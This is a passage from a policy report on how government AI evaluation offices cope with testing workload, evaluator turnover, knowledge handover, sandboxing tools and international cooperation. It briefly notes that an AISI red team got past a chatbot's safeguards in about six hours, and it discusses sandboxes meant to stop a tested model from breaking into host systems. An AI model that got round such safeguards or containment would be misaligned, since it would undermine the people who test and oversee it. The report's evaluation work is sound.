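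The workload adds up quickly. Suppose a small regulator oversees 12 AI systems. Each has four updates and one new use a year, and an incident every two years. If every event led to a full test, the regulator would have to run

$$12 \times (4 + 1 + 0.5) = 66$$

full tests a year. At ten working days each, that is 660 days. A team of three evaluators who each work 200 days a year, and spend half of that time maintaining tests, has only 300. These figures are invented, but 66 tests a year would be a lot even for a larger office. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

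The regulator can fit the work into 300 days by matching the size of the test to the event. It gives each updated system a short automated check, and runs the full test only if a score moves outside limits it has set in advance. Suppose this happens after a quarter of the updates:

| Event | Times a year | Response | Days each | Days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 48 | Short check | 1 | 48 |
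| Short check outside its limits | 12 | Full test | 10 | 120 |
| New use | 12 | Tests for that use only | 5 | 60 |
| Incident | 6 | Tests aimed at the failure | 5 | 30 |
| **Total** | **78** | | | **258** |

The regulator has to set the limits carefully. If the short check consists of five independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck, 23% of the checks will raise a false alarm ($1 - 0.95^5$). That is 11 needless full tests a year, almost the whole allowance. Reducing the chance to 1% for each test cuts the number to about two, but the regulator will then miss more of the small declines.

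If the systems had eight updates a year instead of four, the same plan would take 426 days, and the regulator would have to choose which updates to check. It could check every update of the four systems that could do the most harm and check the other eight systems only twice a year. That would bring the number of short checks back to 48 and the total to about 258 days. This estimate is slightly low, because a check that covers several updates at once is more likely to find a change. A fault in one of the eight systems could also go unnoticed for up to six months. AITE's first-come, first-served rule would be a poor model here, because it would put a harmless update ahead of a serious incident that came in a day later.

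Repeated checks also use up hidden questions. If each of the five short tests has 100 questions, four checks a year require 2,000 fresh questions, about three times the number of images in AITE's quantum test. Developers who don't share information can all receive the same questions, so testing more systems doesn't require more of them. Reusing last quarter's questions would be cheaper and would allow a precise paired comparison with the old scores, but a developer might have trained on them in the meantime. If the developer still offers the previous version of its system, the regulator can make the paired comparison by giving both versions the same fresh questions, which adds mostly computing time.

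## Why evaluators leave, and what leaves with them

The small regulator's testing plan takes 258 days a year, and its three evaluators have 300 between them. If one left, the other two would have 200 and would have to drop more than a fifth of the testing until a replacement had learned the job.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because neither AISI nor CAISSI seems to publish the share of staff who leave each year. ABC News mentioned departures from the American centre in November 2026 but gave no number. In the same month, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page still carried praise from two senior scientists, listed as the former chief scientist and a former research director. Experienced people leave, but outsiders can't tell whether the yearly figure is nearer 10% or 40%.

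Evaluators often leave because their contracts end, companies pay more, politics unsettles the leadership, or budgets shrink. Some leave for other reasons. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained in *Reflections on AISI* that he had started in April 2024 and was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, though he called AISI his favourite job to date. An office has to expect some losses like this however well it treats its staff.

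### Contracts that end

A fixed-term appointment is a public post that ends on a set date unless someone renews it or replaces it with a permanent one. AISI has used them since its early days. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised posts lasting 12 to 24 months and listed the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)". "Not fair and open" refers to appointments made without the fair and open competition through which British civil servants normally get their posts. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can allow such exceptions.

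AISI wanted an exception because the normal process was too slow for the people it hoped to hire, who were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI's department also argued that it could not find the skills it needed elsewhere in government.

The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". It grants a class approval before a department knows whom it will hire, and the department can then make several exceptional appointments under set conditions without asking the Commission about each person. AISI's conditions covered the type of role and required both technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission allowed a small number of appointments at first and raised the limit once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting. It has since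 offered the same route to other organisations.

However, the exceptions last for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* covers senior-paid posts reported for April to September 2025. Fifteen were at AISI, and the Commission approved each one for 24 months. They included the head of testing, the head of alignment, the chief information security officer, a research lead and several engineers, so the limit applied to people who ran parts of the office as well as to specialists on single projects.

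The fifteen are probably only some of AISI's temporary staff, because the list leaves out lower-paid posts and any name withheld for confidentiality. People don't always leave when their approval runs out, since AISI can offer a permanent post through an open competition, but the list doesn't show who stays or leaves.

AISI also asks for a minimum stay. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* listing said applicants had to be able to join for at least 24 months. A 24-month class approval allows anyone hired under it to stay no longer than that minimum.

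The EU AI Office also relies heavily on contract staff. EU staff rules generally limit contract staff at the Commission's headquarters to six years, which is three times as long as a British class approval but still a limit. By headcount, the office's recruitment has gone reasonably well, since it has reached the size the Commission announced in 2024. The contract openings the Commission expects in 2027 can't be used to measure attrition, though, because some may be new posts.

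### Pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays well by civil service standards. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its summer 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance", which lets AISI pay above the normal scale. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary only, which at the top level comes to about £21,600, or 15% of total pay.

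AI companies pay far more than AISI. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a "tour of duty" in government, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's top rate is about $195,000. A package of $2 million a year would be about ten times that, and $2 million over four years would be about two and a half times as much per year. The offers people remember turning down may be higher than what a typical evaluator could get, and part of such a package is usually in shares.

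No government office can close a gap of that size. Paying 100 technical staff $2 million each would cost AISI about £150 million a year, more than twice its budget.

AISI's advertised pay also did not change between 2024 and mid-2026. It still started at £85,000 for Level 4, the grade of many engineers, and reached £135,000 at the top of Level 6. AISI raised the Level 4 base salary from £42,495 to £47,355 but cut the allowance by the same amount, so the only gain was in the pension. If prices rise by 3% a year, unchanged pay loses about 6% of its value in two years.

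An evaluator at Level 7, the top level, cannot get a pay rise within that level because its salary is a single figure. Promotion may not help much either. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert offered between £100,000 and £162,500 for jointly leading about 200 staff, so a new director could earn less than some of the engineers.

It's less clear that pay makes people leave. Everyone at AISI has already accepted a lower salary once, and the best-documented leavers of 2026 went to a nonprofit. Pay probably does more to limit who applies and how many years they feel they can afford to stay.

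### Politics and changes of leadership

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days over his ties to the AI company Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Chris Fall took over in late April and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official said his appointment was "always intended to be temporary". If so, his departure has as much to do with short appointments as with politics.

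Arvind Raman then became acting director. He already had a full-time job as director of NIST, which he had started about three weeks earlier. Before that, according to NIST (2026), he was dean of engineering at Purdue University. Bennet (2026) reported on July 21, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, that officials expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. In early November, about sixteen weeks after the resignation, ABC News found that the head of NIST was still filling in.

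Replacing a director doesn't change benchmark scores, because the director doesn't run the tests. The damage is likely to come more slowly. Developers give CAISI access voluntarily, and they have to rebuild a working relationship with each new head. Evaluators with other offers may also decide that a centre that can lose its director in four days is a risky place to work. That seems plausible, but there is no count of people who left for this reason.

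AISI's leadership has also changed, with less disruption. One of its founding members left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott in autumn 2025 as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont still held the interim post in May 2026.

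The advert for a permanent successor names Ilott as the department's director general for emerging technology and AI. AISI lost its director, but the department kept someone who knew how AISI worked. According to the advert, the new director has to agree to an expected stay of three years, though this isn't binding.

### Budget cuts

In February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) cites an Axios report that the cut might "gut" the US AI Safety Institute. Most probationary employees have recently started their jobs, and they have weaker protection against dismissal, so a cut aimed at them hits a new office much harder than an old one. The institute was little more than a year old. A long-running programme such as TREC could have lost every recent recruit and still kept the people who knew how it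 worked.

The 497 dismissals were only planned. The first round that NIST carried out affected about 70 people across the whole agency, according to press reports in early March 2025, so the larger number shouldn't be counted as staff the institute lost. The plan may still have done some harm, because people who expect to lose their jobs start looking for others, and those with the most sought-after skills find them first.

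Cuts also reduce staff by limiting hiring. None of CAISI's teams was recruiting in September 2026, and AISI's careers page listed no open technical roles that November, though AISI may have been between recruitment rounds. An office that isn't hiring can't replace the people it loses, whatever the reason they left.

### How soon an office loses a test

The risk from key-person dependence is easy to calculate if people leave independently of one another. Let *a* be the share of staff who leave each year, *t* the number of years and *k* the number of people who know the test. The chance that all of them have gone is

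$$P = \left(1 - (1-a)^t\right)^k$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of evaluators leave each year, which fits an office where half of new recruits have gone within about two years. The chance that a given evaluator has left after two years is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. If she is the only one who knows the test, that is also the chance that the office loses that knowledge. If two people know the test, the chance is $0.51^2 \approx 0.26$, and with three it is 0.13.

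If the office had 80 tests, about the size of AISI's cyber misuse suite in 2025, and one expert per test, it could expect 41 tests to have no expert left within two years. With two experts per test, that number would be 21, and with three, about 11.

These figures assume that nobody new learns the tests. If the office brought each test back up to two experts every six months, the chance of losing a given test within two years would fall from 0.26 to about 0.10. Replacing experts promptly therefore reduces the risk slightly more than starting with a third expert.

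The calculation goes wrong when people leave for the same reason. Of AISI's fifteen posts on the Civil Service Commission's list, the department notified the Commission of six on October 24, 2025 and of four on July 4. Those aren't starting dates, but if the contracts began at about the same time, they will end close together, in the second half of 2027. A freeze on renewals in those months could remove most of the group at once.

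Suppose such a freeze has a one-in-five chance of happening within two years and would remove everyone who knows a test. If each person's overall chance of leaving is still 0.51, their chance of leaving without a freeze is $(0.51 - 0.2)/0.8 \approx 0.39$. If three people know the test, the chance of losing it is then $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.39^3 \approx 0.25$, almost twice the earlier figure.

| People who know the test | Chance of losing it if departures are independent | Chance with a possible freeze |
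|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With a possible freeze, each added person reduces the risk by less, and the risk cannot fall below 0.2 however many are added. Staggering the contracts' end dates helps more. If three experts have two-year contracts that end eight months apart, whenever one contract ends, the other two have eight and sixteen months left.

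Colleagues can also leave together by choice. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 to research AI alignment, include AISI's chief scientist and two members of AISI's alignment team, and more researchers from that team are joining them. People who work well together tend to recruit one another, and they often know the same tests.

### What a successor has to rebuild

When an evaluator leaves, an institution can lose her security clearance as well as her knowledge. AISI's advert for a programme manager on its chemistry and biology team requires clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The post may also need a higher level of vetting, which typically requires around ten years. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, but a biologist who moved to London last year may be unable to take over a test that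 uses classified material.

The same advert describes the manager's contacts with defence, health and other government bodies, including arrangements for sharing data and for access to classified computers. A successor can inherit the signed agreements but not the trust of the officials, whose help may be needed at short notice, such as when a developer's model arrives on a Friday and the test has to start on Monday.

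An evaluator's judgement takes the longest to replace. Resolution's founders write that researchers learn which experiments are worth doing through long experience and close mentoring, and that AI models do not yet know this as well as the best researchers do. The founders have an interest in saying so because they are raising money to employ such people, but they also plan to automate as much of their research as they can.

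The Institute for Government's *Moving On* (Sasse and Norris, 2019) estimated that excessive turnover cost the British civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. The estimate leaves out wider effects, such as disrupted projects and poor advice, which Sasse and Norris thought were likely to cost much more. In a testing office, those effects would include wrong results that nobody notices.

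*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian municipalities where the party in power narrowly lost an election with ones where it narrowly won. Close results depend partly on luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. New parties replaced more of the staff in municipal schools, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a small drop equivalent to about one point on an IQ scale. A new party may change other things besides the staff, and a school is very different from an AI laboratory. Still, the study is better evidence than most that replacing many public employees makes a service worse, at least for a while.

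Evaluators on short contracts also spend a larger share of their time on training and handover. If an evaluator needs three months to learn the office's tests and spends her last three months handing them over, those six months take up a quarter of a two-year contract but only a twelfth of a six-year one.

### The case for short terms

Turnover has benefits too, and they are larger in AI than in most fields. An evaluator who left a developer in 2023 knows how companies trained and tested models then, but may not know how they do it now. The New York Times describes a red team at AISI led by a 25-year-old who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. An office that kept the same staff for twenty years would have fewer openings for people like him, some of whom would never apply for a permanent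 job.

People who leave can still be useful. Arcadia Impact's technical lead for Inspect Evals, for example, was a former AISI engineer, and Resolution intends to publish its research openly by default. But former staff can only help with what is public, such as a shared benchmark that needs repair. They can't explain an odd result on a private test whose logs they are no longer allowed to see. The office also can't direct their work. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by hiring them.

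When people move between developers and government, they can also bring conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes to join a company next year has a reason to go easy on its model, and an evaluator who still owns shares in the company has a stronger reason. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a £10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth up to £2.25 million before dilution. That is more than fifteen years' pay at AISI's top rate, so an office can't expect salaries and goodwill to outweigh a shareholding.

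Hogarth sold his shares and stayed at AISI, while Burns left CAISI within days. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would rule out many of the people who understand the models best. Requiring them to sell their shares keeps them available and seems the better rule for most posts, although it doesn't address the conflict of interest that comes from hoping for a future job at a developer.

An office can require staff to report job talks with AI developers and to stay out of tests of the developer concerned. This makes a small team more vulnerable to departures. If three people know a test and one of them can't work on a particular developer's models, only two can run it on those models. The chance of losing both within two years is 0.26, compared with 0.13 for losing all three.

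Mixing permanent and fixed-term contracts would keep much of the benefit of short terms. Suppose one of the three experts on each test has a permanent post, and permanent staff leave at 10% a year. She then has a 0.19 chance of leaving within two years. If the chance that both fixed-term experts leave is 0.26, the chance of losing all three is $0.19 \times 0.26 \approx 0.05$. Allowing for a possible freeze on renewals, which would affect only the two on fixed terms, raises this to $0.19 \times 0.32 \approx 0.06$, compared with 0.25 when all three have contracts that could end together.

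## Passing on know-how before people leave

Having three experts on a test protects an office only if each could run it alone. An evaluator can document her code, settings and protocols, but she has to show a colleague how to get the best out of a model or recognise a broken run. Her contacts at developers trust her personally, so a successor has to earn their trust.

### What written instructions leave out

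Physicists have also had trouble passing on know-how. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that were copying a new type of Canadian laser. Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, although there was plenty to read. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and people who changed jobs. Someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

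The instructions could also mislead people about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British team found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American team used lengths of banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thinks the teams could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. An evaluator should therefore also write down which settings don't matter.

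Even visits may take a while to work. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Physicists in Moscow had reported very high values for about 20 years, and nobody in the West could match them. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they succeeded only after he returned for another week in 1999. The Glasgow team used to accept a value once several runs agreed, while their visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

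Mistakes in that experiment usually make the result too low, as do mistakes in elicitation. A tester who gives up too early will report that a model can't do something when it can, and several equally low scores may convince her that she is right.

Collins divides the knowledge that people pick up through personal contact into five kinds. The examples from a testing office are invented:

| Kind | Why it stays unwritten | Example |
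|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert holds it back or has no space for it | A report leaves out the prompt that worked |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner pay attention to different things | Nobody mentions the time limit because the owner has never changed it |
| Ostensive | It is easier to point at than to describe | What an agent going in circles looks like |
| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | The owner always restarts the server, which happens to clear a fault |
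| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how | Noticing that an answer sounds evasive |

Software is easier to hand over than a laser because an office can copy it exactly. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies, spending at most 40 hours on each. They succeeded at least partly with 86% of the studies that shared both code and data, but with only 33% of those that shared data alone. The first group had only seven studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Studies with well-documented data were reproduced more often, while the quality of the code's documentation made no visible difference as long as the code was shared. An evaluator who is short of time should therefore start by documenting the test questions, including which version and subset she used and how she changed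 them.

Without the original code, clear writing matters more. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers from the text and succeeded with 63.5%. Success was most strongly linked to needing fewer readings of a paper, but also to whether the paper gave its settings and whether an author answered his questions. Gundersen and colleagues put his success rate at 84% once he had contacted the authors. The replies may not explain all of that success, since authors who reply may also write clearer papers, but an office should still question its experts before they leave.

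### What a colleague has to see

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft". AISI gives its staff a checklist with steps such as choosing a baseline, running a pilot and fixing obvious failures. Researchers also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as "evolving norms" and has a working group to coordinate them. A newcomer can read the checklist on her first day, but probably has to tune several models with a colleague before she can tell when to stop tuning.

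Reading transcripts is similar. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scored unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had called steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They searched the logs for words such as "sorry" but missed many refusals, because models refuse in different ways. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and compared its labels with a researcher's.

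A successor could inherit and run that scanner, but the office would still need someone who can label transcripts by hand, because Dubois and colleagues advise rechecking a scanner whenever the model behind it changes. They also note that much of what evaluators know about log analysis exists only in blog posts and internal reports.

The person leaving can teach this with old logs. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The departing employee could label 50 such transcripts and have their successor label the same ones without seeing the answers. They could then spend their time together on the transcripts they labelled differently.

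To take over relationships with developers, the successor should start joining meetings with them several months before the handover, and preferably work with their testers on a real evaluation. The Glasgow physicists came to trust the Russian results after a few days in Moscow, and kept trusting them through months of failed measurements. An email introduction is unlikely to build that much trust. A security clearance can't pass from one person to another, so the office has to apply for the deputy's clearance well before the deputy needs it.

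### AISI's Engineering Playbook

In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a public guide to the software and working methods behind its tests. According to AISI, teams rarely document this work, and each new team starts from scratch. The guide has five layers, with links to the code where AISI has published it.

The first layer, Evaluate, covers the Inspect framework, which runs the tests and keeps the logs. A new office could install Inspect and start with the more than 200 ready-made tests in Inspect Evals. The office would still have to work out which tests help answer its government's questions, and learn to elicit and interpret the results.

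Isolate covers running those tests safely. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three tools: one for getting started with simple environments, one for more complex ones, and one that uses virtual machines for high-risk tests. A protocol helps staff choose how far to restrict the model's tools, its ability to break into the host computer and its access to networks. A new office could take over the tools and the protocol, but senior officials and technical leads have to decide case by case how much risk to accept. AISI was still learning how to make those decisions. Two months after it released the Playbook, it reported the incident that led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests.

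Connect puts a gateway between an office's researchers and the companies whose models they use, so that the office can audit requests and control costs. Another office could copy the design, but it would still have to negotiate access to the models and find people at each developer who will help when something goes wrong.

The Run layer covers a researcher's machine, data and computing power, and the route from an experiment to a finished application. It is probably the hardest layer to copy directly because each government has its own security and purchasing rules. The Scale layer explains how to host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. An office would still need the supercomputer and engineers who can operate it, but an office that tests only smaller models could skip this layer.

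The tools have spread well beyond AISI. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. AISI helped Apollo Research, METR and CAISI adopt the sandboxes, and it reports that other government institutions use Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code.

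These organisations already had experienced evaluators, and some had AISI's help. Their experience is good evidence that the tools work elsewhere, but weak evidence that a new office could learn to test models from the Playbook alone. AISI calls the Playbook a "snapshot" and plans to keep updating it, which will take staff time.

### A handover file for one benchmark

The Playbook describes a whole testing system, but each test also needs its own documentation. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, lists what AISI required from anyone who gave it a test to maintain: a description of the test, notes for future maintainers, structured data about the tasks and logs from a successful attempt. AISI also recommended fixing the version of all software the test depended on.

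A handover file can build on that list. For the invented benchmark of 400 firewall configurations, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Tests whether a model can name the fault in a written configuration. Does not cover repairs or live networks. |
| Data | Version 1.2.0. 5 configurations for a first look, 295 for tuning, 100 for the final score. The attached list shows which is which. |
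| How to run it | One command, with software versions fixed. Five attempts each, no internet. |
| Expected result | The stored reference model scored 62%. A rerun should score between 57% and 67%. |
| Example transcripts | A correct answer, a wrong one, a refusal, an answer cut off by the token limit, and a correct answer that the grader failed. |
| Known faults | The grader wrongly failed 4 of 100 answers that engineers checked by hand. |
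| Reasons | No internet, because public forums discuss similar faults. Rejected a shorter prompt that scored 6 points lower in tuning. |
| What doesn't matter | The order of the questions. |
| People | Owner's contract ends in March 2028 and the deputy's in November 2028. A network engineer settles disputed answers. |
| When to retire it | When three leading models in a row have a saturation index above 0.9. |

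The range for the expected result allows for luck in both runs. Each run has 500 attempts, and if the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, the variance between attempts at the same question averages 1/6. The 95% margin for the difference between two runs is then

$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times \frac{1/6}{500}} \approx 0.05$$

or 5 points. The entries on reasons and on what doesn't matter are the ones a busy evaluator is most likely to skip, and her successor can't recover them from the code.

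### Testing the handover

The office should test the file while its author is still there to correct it. A colleague who has never run the benchmark gets the file and up to 40 hours to run it, the same limit Gundersen and colleagues set. She may not ask the author anything, but she writes down every question she would have asked. If her score falls within the expected range, the written instructions probably work. Afterwards, the author answers her questions in the file.

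Even if the colleague's score matches the owner's, she may not be able to spot a fault. To check this, the owner could give her 20 transcripts, including four from runs deliberately broken by, for example, removing a tool or setting the token limit too low. Someone who picked four transcripts at random would find fewer than one of the broken runs on average. If the colleague finds only one or two, she needs more practice alongside the owner, and a longer handover file is unlikely to help.

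An AI agent could try the file first. *Position* (2026) reports that Paper2Code, which writes code from the text of a paper alone, replicated roughly 45% of the results on a public benchmark. Newer agents can probably do better. The office should check the settings the agent chose as well as its score, because an agent may fill a gap in the file with a lucky guess.

Paired staffing and overlapping contracts give people time to pass on what written records can't cover. Suppose an office has 30 evaluators and 30% leave each year. If each of the nine leavers overlaps with a successor for two months, the office pays for 18 extra months of work, or 5% of its evaluator salaries. Fixed-term contracts help because the office knows the end date from the start and can begin recruiting early, but it may need permission to have two people in one post.

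### Evidence from nuclear plants and software projects

The nuclear industry plans for the loss of knowledge when staff leave because many of its experts are close to retirement. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) offers a method for managing this loss. By the agency's own assessment, the method has proved effective in nuclear power plants.

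Nuclear plants also have more time to prepare. Nuclear Engineering International reported in the late 2010s that about a fifth of Britain's nuclear workforce was due to pass 65 within ten years. That is about 2% a year, far below the 30% in the example above. Only 1% of the industry's new recruits needed to be top experts in their subject, whereas a small testing office may need that level of expertise from most of its hires.

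Such an office can't prepare every handover equally well, so it should start where it expects departures to set it back the most. Suppose one test has a single expert, who has a 51% chance of leaving within two years, and the test would take 12 weeks to rebuild. The expected loss is about six weeks. Another test has two experts, with a 26% chance that both leave in that time, but it would take 30 weeks to rebuild. Its expected loss is about eight weeks, so the office should prepare that handover first, even though the test has a second expert.

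Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They identified each project's main developers by who had written and changed its files, and counted a developer as gone after a year without a contribution. In 315 projects (16%), all the main developers had left at some point. Only 41% of those projects recovered by attracting a new main developer.

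Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with 36,464 projects, including much smaller ones. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and 27% of those recovered. Anyone could read and copy the projects' code, so access to the code isn't enough to produce a successor. But many of the projects may no longer have been needed, and a government can pay someone to take over.

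Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who had rescued a project. The most common help, mentioned by 41% of those who answered the question, was friendly and active owners or members. The most common obstacles were lack of time (26%) and lack of access to the main code repository (19%). In just over half of the rescued projects, all the new main developers had contributed before the old ones left. The survey covers only successful rescues, but it supports two easy precautions, which are giving the deputy real work on the test and giving her full access while the owner can still approve it.

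### Whether documents go out of date too fast

Some evaluators might object that testing methods change too quickly for documents to be worth writing. A prompt that works for one model may not work for the next, and writing handover files takes time away from testing.

Whether the file is worth it depends on how long the test stays in use. Suppose a file takes two days to write and saves a successor 12 days. It pays off if the chance that someone will need it is more than 2/12, or 17%. If 30% of evaluators leave each year, the chance that a test's only expert has left passes 17% after about six months:

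| Time the test stays in use | Chance that its only expert leaves | Average saving | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9% | 1 day | 2 days |
| 6 months | 16% | 2 days | 2 days |
| 1 year | 30% | 3.6 days | 2 days |
| 2 years | 51% | 6.1 days | 2 days |

Black and colleagues want new tests to be hard enough to last 12 to 24 months before models saturate them, so most should be worth documenting. Frequent updates make documentation less worthwhile. If the file for a two-year test needs a day's work every six months, the total work rises to five days, slightly less than the average saving. If it needs a day every three months, the total rises to nine days, and the full file takes more time than it saves on average.

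The objection therefore holds for detailed prompting advice and for experiments that last a few weeks. For those experiments, the office can keep the logs, which Inspect records anyway. But a test's purpose, the origin of its questions and the reasons for its design change much more slowly, and an evaluator can record them in a page or two.

### Permanent posts and rotation

Handover documents and overlaps between outgoing and incoming staff work best if some people stay long enough to train several successors. If an office has 80 tests and one person can know ten of them well, it needs eight permanent technical posts to keep an expert on every test. That would be less than a tenth of AISI's technical staff.

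Those posts need a career path that doesn't force people into management. An office with a single salary at its top technical level, like AISI, could add pay steps for people who maintain important tests and train others. It should also hold open competitions for permanent posts several months before fixed-term approvals run out, since good candidates will otherwise have taken other jobs.

Rotating staff within the office helps it prepare for departures. When an evaluator moves from the cyber team to the biology team, her successor has to do the job without her but can still ask her for help if something breaks. But moving people too often wastes their expertise, because they spend more of their time learning new tests.

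Staff can also spend time at other institutions, which helps permanent employees keep up with new methods. UK AISI lists "expert talent transfers" among the aims of its April 2024 agreement with the American institute, but it isn't clear how many people have moved under it. Such a loan keeps a person's knowledge available to the office only if she comes back or the office can keep working with her.

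An institution can keep benefiting from former employees' knowledge when their work is public. Allaire (2024) described Inspect in *Case study* while leading its development as a staff engineer at AISI. By the time the Playbook came out, he had founded Meridian Labs, which worked with AISI on Inspect Scout, a tool for reading transcripts. AISI could still draw on his knowledge because Inspect is open source. Former staff can't help with private tests in the same way, so the office should offer its permanent posts first to the people who run those tests.

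## Sharing the work between countries

A partner office abroad can keep a test running after a country's own experts have left. At 30% turnover a year, an office with two experts on a test has a 26% chance of losing both within two years. If the partner office also has two experts on that test, and departures from the two offices are independent, the chance of losing all four in that time is about 7% ($0.26^2$). But the partner has to be able to share what it knows, which is much easier for some things than others.

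| What offices could share | How easily it crosses a border | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Very easily | Somebody has to write them down |
| Code | Easily, if it is open source | Each government has its own security rules |
| Results | Easily once published | Full logs can reveal hidden questions or a developer's secrets |
| Test data | Easily if public, otherwise with difficulty | Every extra holder adds to the risk of a leak |
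| Staff | Slowly | Security clearance, and a small team can't spare people |
| Access to closed models | With the most difficulty | The developer has to agree, and its government may object |

Offices would gain most from sharing the items at the bottom of the table. According to AISI, Canada's institute argues for openness about an evaluation's aims and methods but would withhold hacking datasets and details of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Tests in these areas also have the fewest experts.

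### How the Network changed

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In its launch announcement, the US AI Safety Institute said the Network aimed to advance "the science of AI safety". The launch included a joint mission statement, a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

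In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new focus as rigorous measurement. The American aims are more political. CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

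The narrower purpose probably helped keep the Network together, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error. The Network has since produced the best-practice document for outside testers, but its most useful work for a testing office may be three joint tests it ran before it changed its name.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Two of the benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The teams knew that both were probably saturated, but they wanted to test their own procedures more than the model. These are the scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation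 Models*:

| Team | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning.

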